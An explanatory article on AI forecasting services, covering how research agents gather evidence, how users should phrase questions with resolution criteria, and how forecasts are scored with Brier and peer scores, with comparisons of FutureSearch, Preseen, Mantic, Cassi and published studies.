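# AI forecasting services: how research agents estimate probabilities for users' questions, and how to judge their accuracy

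## What an AI forecasting service does

An AI forecasting service answers questions about the future with probabilities. A user types in a question, AI programs search the web for evidence, and a few minutes later the user gets a probability, the reasoning behind it and a list of sources. Researchers call this kind of work judgmental forecasting. A sales projection can extrapolate from years of past figures, but no such record exists for whether a particular government will fall by spring, so a forecaster has to read about the case, find out how often similar events have happened before (the base rate) and make a judgment. Until recently, only people could do this well, and it took them a long time.

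### One question from start to finish

In July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander tried out FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, and described the test in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. He wanted to know how likely Intercept, a project started by some Silicon Valley philanthropists to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, was to succeed. "Success" is too vague to forecast, so he asked instead for the probability that the rate of colds would halve by 2040.

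After two minutes, the system had started three subagents (additional AI agents that each research part of the question), read 16 websites, and begun examining whether a certain air-cleaning standard could spread to ordinary homes by 2040. After five minutes, it returned a probability of 7%, with 212 sources, at a cost of $8.

According to the explanation that came with the estimate, several things would all have to go right. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and fifty years of vaccine work has failed against them. The COVID lockdowns reduced rhinovirus, the most common cause, only modestly, and it quickly returned. Intercept's own roadmap put commercial products at least five to seven years away, which leaves little time for late-stage trials, approval and mass use, and its budget of under $500 million looked too small. People would then have to keep using a nasal spray against a mild illness.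 Even if colds did halve, that might be hard to demonstrate, because the United States does not routinely count them and the pandemic distorted the baseline.

The difficulty of counting colds lowers the chance that anyone will be able to *show* that they halved, which is not quite the same as the chance that they will halve. The single figure of 7% combines the two, and a reader who cares about the biology would want separate estimates.

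Alexander put the same question to Preseen, a rival service, and got 8.8%. A human expert said 5 to 10%, depending on how one read the ambiguous wording. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but forecasters who draw on the same published material can make the same mistake, and the outcome will not be known until 2040.

### The parts of the system

At the centre of such a service is a language model, a program of the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learns from an enormous body of text how to produce text of its own. By itself it makes a poor forecaster. Agarwal (2026), in *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions*, gives some reasons: its knowledge stops at the date of its training, it picks up the slant of whatever it retrieves, and it will readily produce a confident number with nothing underneath. (Aditya Agarwal led an investment in Preseen, so he has a stake in the claim that a plain model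 isn't enough.)

Letting the model look things up is part of the remedy. A research agent is a language model that runs its own searches, reads pages and chooses what to search for next. This is how the system in the colds example got from a question about viruses to a search on household air cleaning, though no one had told it that ventilation mattered.

The other part is the scaffold, the program around the model that sets its steps, prompts and tools and merges its answers. Two services can use the same underlying model and give different forecasts because their scaffolds differ. One might have the model find a base rate first, while another has it start with today's news. Preseen's scaffold runs separate agents on primary records and then reconciles their estimates, in the hope that their errors won't all be in the same direction. Users don't see most of this. Alexander found the experience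 much like using any other AI product, but slower and more expensive.

The user supplies the question, ideally with resolution criteria, the written rule for deciding the outcome. FutureSearch's *Forecast*, the reference page for the company's main tool, gives the example of whether the US Federal Reserve will cut interest rates by at least a quarter of a percentage point before July 1, 2027. Under its criteria, a single cut of that size is enough, but it must come at a meeting of the Fed's rate-setting committee. Two people applying those criteria to the news would agree on the answer. The colds question had no criteria this precise. Halving "the rate of colds" could mean half as many colds or half as many people who catch one in a given year, and a drop in repeat infections would lower the first figure much more than the second.

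### Telling a good forecast from a bad one

One forecast proves very little. If colds do halve by 2040, the 7% may have been a blunder, or 2040 may simply turn out to be one of the 7 cases in 100. Judging a forecaster takes many questions and a rule for adding them up. The commonest rule is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over all *N* questions:

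Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores exactly 0.25, so that score is a useful baseline for knowing nothing. The rule is designed to penalize confident errors heavily. For example, the 7% forecast that colds will halve will add about 0.005 to the sum if they do not halve and about 0.86 if they do.

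A forecaster is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 70 of every 100 events given a 70% chance should happen. Forecasts must be well calibrated to be taken at face value, but calibration alone doesn't make them useful. If 30 of 100 questions turn out yes, a forecaster that answered 30% to every question would be perfectly calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.21, but its forecasts wouldn't help users tell which events were more likely.

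Brier scores also depend on how hard the questions were. Anyone can get a good score on an easy question, such as whether the sun will rise tomorrow. For this reason Metaculus, a website where people and bots forecast the same public questions, uses a peer score, which measures how much better a forecaster did than the others on the same question. A score of zero means the forecaster did as well as the others did on average.

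AI forecasters are usually compared with two groups of people. Superforecasters, as defined in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research, are people with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Pro Forecasters are highly ranked forecasters whom Metaculus pays to serve as its human benchmark. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the latest match between Pro Forecasters and bots, ten Pro Forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots, though by a margin well within the range of luck.

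The remaining benchmark is the price on a prediction market such as Kalshi or Polymarket, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 30 cents, the price implies a roughly 30% chance of the event.

### How the field began

Zou and colleagues, in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), gathered thousands of tournament questions and an archive of dated news, and found that the language models of the time forecast far worse than people. Halawi and colleagues, in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), had models search for news, reason about it and pool several forecasts. Their system reached a Brier score of 0.179, against 0.149 for the human crowd. In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, released a free public bot called FiveThirtyNine, which Phan,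 Zeng and colleagues describe in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (2024). Within seconds, OpenAI's GPT-4o model wrote search queries, summarised the articles it found, weighed reasons for and against, adjusted for the news media's bias toward negative and sensational stories, and checked a tentative probability before giving a final one. On 177 past Metaculus questions, they reported 87.7% accuracy for the bot and 87.0% for the crowd. Other forecasters, including Alexander, soon disputed this comparison. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024), Alexander also likened the bot's basic structure to that of earlier systems such as FutureSearch, which was already operating. More companies followed, including Preseen. Theo Summer, one of its two founders, had once built a forecasting tool on GPT-4 and abandoned it because it made mathematical errors. According to Agarwal, Summer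 built the same tool again in 2025 and won a Metaculus bot tournament with it.

### Who offers forecasts, and at what price

FutureSearch is the easiest service for an outsider to try. In July 2026 Alexander knew of no other of its kind that was open to the public. Its founders are Dan Schwarz, formerly the chief technology officer of Metaculus, and Lawrence Phillips. New users get $20 of free credit, and after that FutureSearch charges $20 or $99 a month, with top-up packs for heavier use. What a question costs depends on how hard it is and on which of two effort levels the user picks:

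| Effort level | Time per question | Price per question |
|---|---|---|
| Low | about 3 to 5 minutes | $0.25 to $3 |
| High (the default) | about 5 to 10 minutes | $2 to $5 |

At these prices, the colds question should now cost no more than $5, down from the $8 that Alexander paid in July. A user who uploads 200 questions without changing the default setting will pay the high rate for each one, or between $400 and $1,000 in total.

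FutureSearch offers its forecaster through a web page for single questions and a Python interface that takes a table of questions and fills in a forecast and a rationale for each row. It also offers connectors, add-ons that let a chatbot or coding assistant such as Claude, Gemini, Codex or Cursor call the forecaster during a conversation. In one sample request, the user asks what a household will spend on energy over ten years if it installs a heat pump next year or runs its old gas boiler until the boiler fails, and tells the assistant to use the information it has about the house. A connector suits this question because the user may have already told the chatbot about the boiler's condition, which the forecaster couldn't find on the web.

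The form of the answer depends on the question. For a quantity or a date, FutureSearch returns a range, with a 10% chance that the outcome falls below it and a 10% chance that it falls above. For a contest, it gives each candidate a probability, and these add up to 100%. It can also make a decision forecast, which estimates the same outcome under each option someone could choose, such as different offers on a house. For yes-or-no questions, it always gives a probability between 3% and 97%, so it cannot distinguish a one-in-fifty risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk. This limits its usefulness to people concerned about rare disasters.

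Preseen sells to institutions. A client submits a question with a deadline and gets a probability in about fifteen minutes. The system then keeps updating that probability as news comes in. When Agarwal announced the investment at the end of July 2026, the product was in early access, and large hedge funds, an asset manager and a financial data company were testing it. Individuals could join a waiting list. Agarwal doesn't give a price.

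Mantic, a London company founded by Ben Day and Toby Shevlane, a former Google DeepMind researcher, aims its service at businesses and governments. Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025) reports that its first funding was $4 million. The company set out to forecast events ranging from supply chain disruptions to geopolitical shocks, according to UKTN's *AI startup that ‘predicts’ world events emerges from stealth with £3m* (2025). Corporate risk departments worry about these events, and they are likely to want ongoing monitoring of many questions more than a one-off answer.

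Cassi is easiest to judge by its tournament results. Its bot was in fourth place and Mantic's in fifth on August 20, 2026, partway through that summer's Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots, according to the leaderboard in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). Lightning Rod focuses on an earlier stage, using the recorded outcomes of past events to train language models to forecast.

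Two other organisations offer related products or services. In *Work With Us*, Metaculus invites organisations to get in touch about automated forecasts, tests of their own models, or a private tournament in which many bots compete on the client's questions. Three co-founders of Elon Musk's company xAI launched Epochal in November 2026. Its first product is an archive that lets AI agents browse the web as it stood on a past date, so that developers can train and test them, according to *Three xAI co-founders launch Epochal to teach AI to predict the future* (Constantin, 2026). Epochal does not yet answer users' questions.

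### The alternatives

Before these services existed, someone who wanted a careful probability could hire human forecasters. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's research, assigns teams of superforecasters to clients' questions, and TechRound's *Good Judgment Inc launches FutureFirst forecast monitoring tool* describes forecasts that the company updates daily and shows with the forecasters' comments. These forecasts are high in quality but expensive. Astral Codex Ten estimates that hiring a human team for a question like the one about colds would cost tens of thousands of dollars, thousands of times the price of an automated forecast, and take weeks. De Neufville, a skilled forecaster who has been working with Preseen, estimates that an AI system can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take him a week.

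An AI forecasting service differs from a human forecasting team in more than price. Clients of a human team pay partly for the long conversation at the start about what the question means. The AI service's low price also changes which questions people ask. Few people would commission a panel to find out whether a charity they had just read about will succeed, but many would spend $5 on an AI forecast, then another $5 on a reworded question if the first answer turned out to be about something slightly different.

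A prediction market is cheaper still, because anyone can read the price for free, and its traders have money at risk. But somebody has to have listed the question, and enough traders have to care about it. A contract on colds in 2040 would tie up a trader's money for fourteen years, so even if an exchange listed one, its price might not be very informative. The wording can also mislead users, since traders profit from any gap between the written criteria and what an ordinary reader takes the question to mean. Where a good market does exist, a user can combine it with a forecasting service. FutureSearch recommends submitting the current price along with the question, though the resulting forecast is then no longer independent of the market.

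People can also ask an ordinary chatbot, which many already pay for. Astral Codex Ten estimates that standard models are about nine to twelve months behind the specialised services, a small disadvantage for a casual question. Alexander suggests a prompt that tells the chatbot to think like a superforecaster and answer with a probability. If the question is badly formed, the prompt tells the chatbot to rewrite it and check the new version with the user before continuing.

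## Stating a question the service can answer

Alexander's prompt leaves the chatbot to fix a badly formed question. On a paid service, it is cheaper for the user to fix the question first, because the agents will research whatever meaning they settle on and the service will charge for it. In its online guide *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, FutureSearch blames bad questions for most bad forecasts. The company sells forecasts and so has an interest in blaming the questions, but its example is fair. "Will Waymo expand to London?" has no single answer, because "expand" could mean issuing a press release, getting a testing permit or carrying a paying passenger, and these may happen many months apart.

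### From a worry to a question

Suppose a London minicab driver asks, "Are driverless taxis coming to London?" On the loosest reading, the answer became yes in October 2025, when Waymo (2025) announced plans to offer rides there the following year. On another reading, they arrived on September 3, 2026, when Uber and the British company Wayve opened what Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) calls the city's first self-driving taxi service. But a person still sits behind the wheel of each car, because the cars run under private-hire licences, which legally require a human driver (Popa, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, 2026). Britain opened a separate route to driverless permits in May, but the new service didn't use it.

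The strictest reading requires a paid ride with no safety driver, which Waymo had not offered by late November 2026. It still needed a vehicle listing, a permit and the consent of the city's transport authority, and it usually spends months on free or employee-only rides before it charges the public. FutureSearch's *When will Waymo first offer a paid commercial driverless ride* forecasts that a launch is unlikely before mid-2027 and most plausible in early 2028. For the driver asking about June 30, 2027, a good forecast could therefore be close to 100% if the system counts rides with a human at the wheel, or low if it counts only rides without one.

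The driver therefore has to choose which event to ask about. Robotaxis threaten minicab fares mainly once they can run without a paid human, so the strict reading fits the driver's worry. Which company does this first makes no difference to the driver, and asking about any company instead of Waymo alone can only raise the probability.

The remaining steps are the date, the source that will settle the matter, and the edge cases. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, published the instructions that they gave to question-writing agents at FutureSearch, and most of these work just as well for people. The question needs a start date as well as a deadline, with a time zone. The source must exist when the deadline comes, which rules out a one-off consultancy report that may never appear. For an event that newspapers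 could hardly miss, "credible reporting" with a few named outlets is enough. Ten people who read the question and the source should broadly agree on the outcome. The driver might end up with this:

> Will any company carry a fare-paying member of the public on a trip within Greater London, in a car with no company staff on board, between January 1 and December 31, 2027 (London time)? The question resolves yes if Reuters, the Associated Press or the BBC reports such a trip by January 14, 2028, and no otherwise. Free rides and employee rides do not count. Remote monitoring is allowed.

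The last two sentences deal with edge cases, and so does "no company staff on board" in the first. Without that phrase, it could be unclear whether a car with a safety driver in the passenger seat counts. FutureSearch suggests checking a forecast's rationale for this kind of ambiguity. If the agents spent their effort working out what the words mean, the criteria were too loose.

A precise question may still not address the user's concern. A single paid driverless trip would resolve this question as yes, even though it would cost the driver nothing. Bosse and colleagues recommend proxies like this, such as using more than ten missiles fired within 24 hours to represent a war between China and Taiwan, because "missile" is easier to define than "war". The user has to check that the proxy is close enough to what matters to them. The driver may learn more by asking how many paid driverless rides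 a week London will have in December 2028.

One of the instructions doesn't suit ordinary users. Bosse and colleagues wanted hard test questions, so they told their agents to adjust numerical thresholds until the probability was, ideally, between 30% and 70%. Someone whose loan comes due if revenue drops below $2 million should ask about $2 million, even if the probability is only 4%.

### The shape of the answer

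FutureSearch accepts questions with five shapes of answer:

| Shape | Example | What comes back | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Will OpenAI's shares trade publicly before July 1, 2027? | One probability | One event and one deadline |
| Number | What will a barrel of Brent crude oil cost on December 31, 2026? | Percentiles from the 10th to the 90th | The user names the unit; the values never fall from one percentile to the next |
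| Date | When will OpenAI's shares first trade? | The same percentiles, as dates | The later percentiles can be "never" |
| Exclusive categories | Which party will win the most seats at the next UK general election? | One probability per option | 2 to 50 options, exactly one of which must come true; the total is 100% |
| Nested thresholds | Will Brent crude be above $80, $90, $100? | One probability per threshold | 2 to 50 thresholds, loosest first; the probabilities never rise down the list |

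Other services have fewer. Lightning Rod's *Recipes* lists three: yes/no, a number and multiple choice.

A yes/no question suits a decision that depends on one event by a fixed date. A question with several categories suits a contest between candidates, because it makes their probabilities add up to 100%. Metaculus does the same for its human forecasters when exactly one option can occur. If a user ran a separate yes/no forecast for each candidate, each run would research its candidate in isolation, and the results might add up to 120%.

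Because the probabilities of categories must total 100%, an incomplete list distorts them. FutureSearch's *Forecast Categorical and Threshold Questions* gives the example of a list that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google when the true answer might be Meta. Suppose the right probabilities are 40%, 25% and 15% for those three and 20% for Meta. If Meta is missing, the other three become 50%, 31% and 19%. An "Other" option prevents this. Overlapping options also distort the figures. A price under $100 is also under $120, so these are thresholds, and entering them as categories forces their probabilities to total 100% even though both can be true. FutureSearch adds that beyond about ten options the extra detail is usually noise.

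A user can ask about an uncertain quantity in two ways: by asking for the chance that it passes certain thresholds, or by asking for a number, which the service estimates with percentiles. Thresholds are better when something changes at particular levels or when the user cares about extremes. For example, if the 90th percentile for the oil price is $100, the chance of a price above $150 is at most 10%, but the percentiles don't show whether it is 8% or 0.1%.

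### Asking when or how much

FutureSearch advises asking when something will happen rather than whether it will happen by a certain date, which is many people's first instinct. For example, its *Turn Claude into an Accurate Forecaster* gives a median date of October 20, 2027 for OpenAI's stock market listing, with an 80% chance that the date falls between April 2027 and February 2029. That forecast implies that the chance of a listing before July 2027 is between 10% and 50%, and that the chance of one before January 2028 is between 50% and 90%. A user who asked only about the July cutoff would be told "probably not", and a user who asked only about the January cutoff would be told "probably". The date forecast answers both questions and also gives the chance of a long delay. It also keeps the user from picking an arbitrary cutoff and then treating it as important.

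The same goes for quantities. "Will we have 2,000 subscribers?" gets the same yes from 2,001 as from 20,000.

A cutoff is still the right choice when the real world has one, such as the expiry of an option or a grant that lapses in March. A "when" question also needs its event defined as carefully as any other. FutureSearch's *Published forecasts* records that Anthropic's shares were priced on November 18, 2026 and began trading on November 19, so the answer to "Did Anthropic go public by November 18?" depends on whether going public means pricing or trading. FutureSearch reports that it had forecast the pricing date, with a median of November 24 and a range from November 18 to February 15, so the outcome fell on the first day of the range.

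Forecasts of numbers can be scored as readily as forecasts of yes/no outcomes. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* describes FutureSearch's own test set, which has 392 numerical questions and 1,515 yes/no questions. The numerical forecasts are scored with the ranked probability score, which is related to the Brier score.

### Facts the web doesn't have

Research agents can look up the history of London's taxi rules, but users have to supply facts the agents can't find, such as a private company's cancellation rate, a family's savings or what a charity tried last year. FutureSearch asks users to state these facts plainly and date them. They should cover who is deciding, how large they are, how much money and time they have, what constrains them, and what happens if they do nothing. FutureSearch also warns users never to paste in numbers from an earlier forecast, because the agents will treat those numbers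 as established facts.

In FutureSearch's example, a company wants to know how many subscribers it will have in a year if it doesn't change its price. When the question included no facts about the company, the forecast's 10th and 90th percentiles were 660 and 22,000 subscribers. Adding two sentences about how many subscribers the company had and how many joined and cancelled each month narrowed that range to 1,900 to 2,480.

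The narrower range is certainly more useful, but nobody yet knows whether it is more accurate. Most of the first range's width came from uncertainty about which company was asking, since the system had to assume a typical one. The two sentences removed that uncertainty but didn't reduce uncertainty about the future, such as whether a rival will launch or a recession will begin. They could even do harm if the subscriber count was six months old, because the forecast would be just as narrow but centred on the wrong number. A good 10th-to-90th percentile range contains the outcome about 80% of the time, and checking that takes many questions of this kind with known outcomes.

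### Questions from prediction markets

Questions from Kalshi or Polymarket already have resolution criteria, which users should paste in word for word. FutureSearch says paraphrased fine print is the most common reason a forecast disagrees with a market "for the wrong reason".

In early 2026, Polymarket and Kalshi both had contracts on whether Ali Khamenei would be out as Iran's supreme leader by the end of February. Reports of his death emerged on February 28. Polymarket's rules had no exception for death, so dying counted as being out (DeFi Rate, *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*). Kalshi's rules did have one, and the exchange halted trading and paid holders the last price before the news (Finance Magnates, *‘Khamenei Out’ Market Becomes Legal Headache for Kalshi*). Traders responded with a $54 million class action (Fox Business, *Prediction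 market Kalshi sued over $54M Iranian leader bets*). Polymarket's rules required a "consensus of credible reporting", and traders disputed whether one existed by the deadline. On March 3, its payouts on more than $115 million of bets were still on hold (Bloomberg, *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei’s Time of Death Debated*, 2026).

To illustrate the exception's effect with invented numbers, suppose a forecaster in mid-February gave Khamenei a 5% chance of leaving office alive by the deadline and a 15% chance of dying. On Polymarket, a contract that pays $1 would be worth 20 cents. On Kalshi, the contract pays only the last price if he dies, so a fair price *p* satisfies *p* = 0.05 + 0.15*p*, which gives about 6 cents. A user who shortened both sets of rules to "Khamenei out by end of February?" would get one forecast near 20% and wrongly conclude that the Kalshi contract was underpriced.

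Kalshi splits its rules between a primary and a secondary field, and users can easily copy only the first. An event's page often covers many contracts, one per candidate or date, so the user also has to copy the rules for the right contract. The user can decide separately whether to include the current price.

### Letting agents write and settle the questions

FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* estimates that it takes more than 1,000 hard questions to tell a good forecaster from a great one. Writing and settling that many questions by hand is slow. Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch had agents do both.

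Question generation started with 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. One agent read each text, searched the web and proposed up to seven rough questions, and another added criteria. The web search was needed because, in earlier trials without it, models proposed outdated questions, such as whether a space mission would fly in 2025 when its operator had already moved it to 2026. Other agents then rated each of the 14,073 candidates on quality, ambiguity and whether an agent could settle it. Only candidates with the top rating on all three were kept, and removing duplicates left 1,499, about one in nine.

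In January 2026, three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up the outcomes. They disagreed on 131 questions, and for those an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 also took part. To check the results, an expert forecaster settled a random 100 questions by hand, annulling 3 because the data needed to settle them was unavailable. The expert found 4 errors by the agents. They had wrongly answered yes to one question and no to another, and had answered two that they should have annulled.

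The estimates that about 96% of questions are sound and about 95% are resolved correctly come from those 100 questions. Bosse and colleagues assumed beforehand that every error rate was equally likely, which is equivalent to adding one imaginary failure and one success to the observed counts. That gives (3 + 1)/(100 + 2), or 3.9%, for unsound questions and (4 + 1)/(100 + 2), or 4.9%, for wrong resolutions. The 95% intervals are wide, running from 1.1% to 8.4% for unsound questions and from 1.6% to 9.8% for wrong resolutions.

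Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, so the agents may have done better than its human writers, but the first interval just reaches that figure. The comparison also favors the agents because their questions all closed within about three months and had been filtered for being easy to settle. Outside forecasters read 149 of the questions and rejected 12 (8%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. That is higher than the agents' annulment rate, but a flawed question can still settle without trouble if the flaw turns out not to matter.

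Wrong resolutions make good forecasters look worse than they are. A 90% forecast of something that happened has a Brier score of 0.01, but if the resolver records a no, the score becomes 0.81. The same mistake makes no difference to a 50% forecast. For a well-calibrated forecaster with a true Brier score of *B*, if the resolver reverses a random share *e* of the outcomes, the expected result is:

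measured score = *B* + *e*(1 − 4*B*)

If 5% of outcomes were reversed, a perfect forecaster would score 0.05, and a forecaster with a true score of 0.10 would score 0.13. The gap between any two well-calibrated forecasters would shrink by a fifth, so it would take more questions to tell them apart. The effect in this study was probably smaller, because only 2 of the 100 outcomes were reversed. At that rate, the best forecaster's measured score of 0.134 corresponds to a true score of about 0.124.

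The formula assumes that errors are random, and they may not be. Bosse and colleagues found that agents struggle to establish that something obscure did not happen and to use databases that require filling in a search form. The Gemini agents wrongly resolved a question about additions to a US sanctions list because they took an empty web search as proof that there had been none. A resolver that makes this mistake often will record too many noes, which inflates the measured accuracy of any forecaster that leans toward no. Checking by hand took the expert 13 minutes per question on average, or about 325 hours for a set of this size. A company with twenty questions of its own could check them in an afternoon.

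## Gathering the evidence

Once a question is defined, the system has to find relevant facts, including events since its language model was trained. Some systems run one batch of searches and then forecast. Others search, read the results, and use them to decide what to search for next.

### One batch of searches, or many in turn

The simpler design is one-shot retrieval. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this kind. A language model reads the question and writes search queries for news archives. It then ranks the resulting articles by relevance and summarises them, and the forecast draws on the summaries. Because the model writes all its queries before reading any articles, it cannot follow up on what they contain. If an article mentions a court case that will decide the matter, the system has no way to look up the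 case.

Iterative search removes that limit. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a forecasting system that searches iteratively, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, and includes the record of one run. President Trump had ordered the Gulf of Mexico renamed in January 2025, and the question for that run was whether the reference site WorldAtlas would show "Gulf of America" before July 1.

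The agent started at 50%. Its first search suggested that attempts to rename places usually fail, so it lowered its estimate to 5%. It then found that Google Maps had already changed its label, and raised the estimate to 65%. Six more steps produced no decisive evidence. It then searched for how WorldAtlas makes its maps and found that they are fixed images, which don't change when Google's do. It estimated that such sites take one to three years to update, and submitted 28%. The change had not happened by the deadline.

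That last search is odd unless you already know what Google had done, so a system that wrote all its queries at the start would probably not have included it. Iterative search doesn't always find such evidence, though. Murphy ran the same question five times, and only one run found the fixed images.

The system is named after the notes that the model has to write after each step. They record a probability, the model's confidence (low, medium or high), the main evidence on each side, the questions still open, and why the probability moved. The model decides the size of each revision without a formula. A run lasts at most ten steps. The program shows the model only short extracts from its search results and saves the full pages to files, and a cheaper model summarises the pages that look promising. Other agents commonly add everything they find to one growing text, in which an important detail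 is easy to overlook.

Agents can also read material that few human forecasters would bother with. De Neufville says that for one Metaculus Cup question, Preseen's agent read Amharic-language election results in PDFs from Ethiopia's election board. For another, it monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. He thinks people often substitute judgment for proper analysis that would take too long, and that agents seldom need to.

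### Dividing up the work

Most services use several agents per question. FutureSearch has published the design of a pipeline that looks for mispriced contracts on Kalshi, with results from a run on February 26, 2026. It first discards markets where web research is at a disadvantage, which costs about one cent per market. These include markets on reality shows that have already been filmed, because insiders know the outcome, and markets on sports and cryptocurrency, because specialised traders have better data.

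For each remaining question, one agent establishes the current state of affairs and how much time is left. Five others then work in parallel from its findings:

- One looks for base rates.
- One identifies the factors most likely to decide the outcome.
- One collects the opinions of experts and of other markets.
- One makes the best case that the contract is too cheap.
- One makes the best case that it is too expensive.

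Every agent must run at least one web search. Research and forecasting together cost about 60 cents per question.

The two opposing briefs are meant to stop the system from settling on one side early and then looking for support. This is sensible, but it isn't clear how much it helps. In a Metaculus survey, one bot maker reported starting with 13 roles, including a proponent and an opponent, then cutting them because accuracy hadn't risen in proportion to the cost.

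FutureSearch's pipeline puts all six reports into one dossier, which three forecasting runs then read, so a wrong fact in the dossier reaches all three forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Bridgewater AIA Labs, part of the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, in which ten agents each research the whole question separately. Each agent decides what to search for and when to stop. A supervising agent then reads their reasoning, picks out the points on which they disagree, and runs more searches to settle them, often to look up a base rate or check a claim. If one agent has a fact wrong, the others will often contradict it, but if all ten took the fact from the same bad article, no disagreement will reveal the error.

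Cassi's system does more to select its evidence. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), it breaks the question into sub-questions, writes queries for them, retrieves current material and filters it for relevance and recency before any model makes a forecast. The recency filter should keep the models from relying on last month's poll when yesterday's is available. If it were too strict, it could also remove older documents that still matter, such as the law that sets an election date.

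### How much searching helps

Some early studies found that letting a model search didn't improve its forecasts at all. Alur and colleagues suspected that the searching had been poor. They tested this on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's public benchmark, which draws some of its questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites and generates others from data series such as share prices. They tried two commercial search services, which they don't name, and used each in two ways. In the fixed version, the model wrote three queries, received the results and made its forecast. In the agent-led version, it could search as often as it liked and follow up on what it found. With no search at all, the Brier score was 0.1230. The scores with search were:

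| Search service | Fixed search | Agent-led search |
|---|---|---|
| Service A | 0.1174 | 0.1140 |
| Service B | 0.1217 | 0.1182 |

Agent-led search beat fixed search by about 0.0034 with either service. Switching from B to A gained slightly more, about 0.0042, so on these questions the choice of search service mattered at least as much as whether the agent led the search. Alur and colleagues suggest that A did better because it gives direct answers to narrow questions, while B returns web pages with little relevant text. Fixed search with B was barely better than no search, which fits the early studies.

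Alur and colleagues also point out that forecasters in earlier tests could often see the market price, which already reflects much of the news. Their own figures support this explanation only weakly, because search helped almost as much when the price was visible as when it was hidden. On questions drawn from prediction markets, search improved the score from 0.116 to 0.085 with the price hidden and from 0.103 to 0.075 with it visible.

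Search made far more difference in a live test. In August 2025, the AIA Forecaster forecast open prediction markets, so no outcome could leak into the research. On the 64 markets that closed by August 26, it scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than the version without search, so that version must often have been confidently wrong. The sample is small, but the gap is large. Recent news should matter most for markets that close within days, so search would probably help less with a question about 2040.

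Murphy's experiments help to separate what search contributes from what the running notes contribute. Murphy removed one part of the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster at a time and reran it on 400 past ForecastBench questions, with market prices hidden. Murphy reports the results on a different index; converted to Brier scores, they are roughly:

| Version | Market questions | Data questions |
|---|---|---|
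| Full system | 0.052 | 0.146 |
| Without the running notes | 0.065 | 0.175 |
| One batch of five searches | 0.045 | 0.231 |
| No web search | 0.098 | 0.151 |

The notes improved forecasts on both kinds of question. On average, their effect was almost as large as that of web search, as Murphy says, but on market questions, losing search worsened forecasts more than three times as much as losing the notes. On data questions, losing search made no significant difference, probably because the agent has separate tools for fetching the figures.

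In the third row of the table, iterative search had no clear advantage on market questions. A single batch of searches did at least as well as the full system, though its small lead could be chance. The single batch did worse than the full system only on data questions, where it also did much worse than the version that didn't search at all. Murphy had already turned off web search for temperature questions in the full system because noise from web pages obscured the statistics, and something similar may have happened here.

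Murphy's results therefore give no reason to prefer iterative search for the questions most users ask, such as those about an election or a merger. Alur and colleagues' results favour it, but their scores combine market and data questions. The evidence that searching helps is much stronger than the evidence about how to search. Murphy also mostly used one model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and warns that the findings may not apply to other models.

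### Whether the search provider matters

Alur and colleagues found a clear difference between two search services. But when Metaculus compared bots using different search providers over three tournament seasons in 2025, no provider had a statistically significant advantage, and the leading provider changed from season to season (Metaculus, 2026).

The comparison continued in spring 2026, when Metaculus ran eleven bots that all used the DeepSeek-R1 model but had different search setups. Perplexity's Sonar Pro came first with an average peer score of 3.47 per question, followed by AskNews, a news search service, with 3.23. The 95% intervals ran from about −2 to 9 for Sonar Pro and from about −0.3 to 7 for AskNews.

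These results don't show that all providers are equally good, because the test could easily miss a moderate difference between two search engines. It couldn't even clearly distinguish searching from not searching, since one of the eleven arrangements did no research and its interval still overlapped with that of AskNews. The results do suggest that a user shouldn't pay much extra for a service because of the search engine it uses.

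Using several search providers may help more than finding the best one. In *Helpful vs. Harmful Complexity for Forecasting*, a bot maker reports that different search bots each seemed to find a significant number of relevant facts that the others had missed. Metaculus recommends combining two or three sources, partly because bots with more sources tended to score higher in its fall 2025 survey, with a correlation of 0.42. In the following spring's survey, the correlation fell to 0.19, which could easily be chance.

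### Checking the research behind a forecast

Users can't repeat an agent's research, but they can spot some of the most common errors by reading its rationale. *Better AI Fact Finding Through Model Choice*, written by a bot maker, describes the reasoning of AI forecasters as generally fine and invented facts as their major weakness. Several of the bot makers Metaculus surveyed also named research as the bottleneck. One said many of their bot's mistakes came from not having the latest value of the number in question.

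Stale information is easiest to catch when a question is nearly settled. In FutureSearch's February 26 run, the largest disagreement with Kalshi was over whether SpaceX would launch more than 12 rockets that month. The market price implied a 6% chance, while the system estimated 45%. With about two days of February left, the answer depended mostly on how many launches had already happened, so the agents were more likely than the traders to have the wrong count. A user who sees a gap like this should look up the current figure before believing either side. In general, the rationale should give the latest value and its date, which should be recent.

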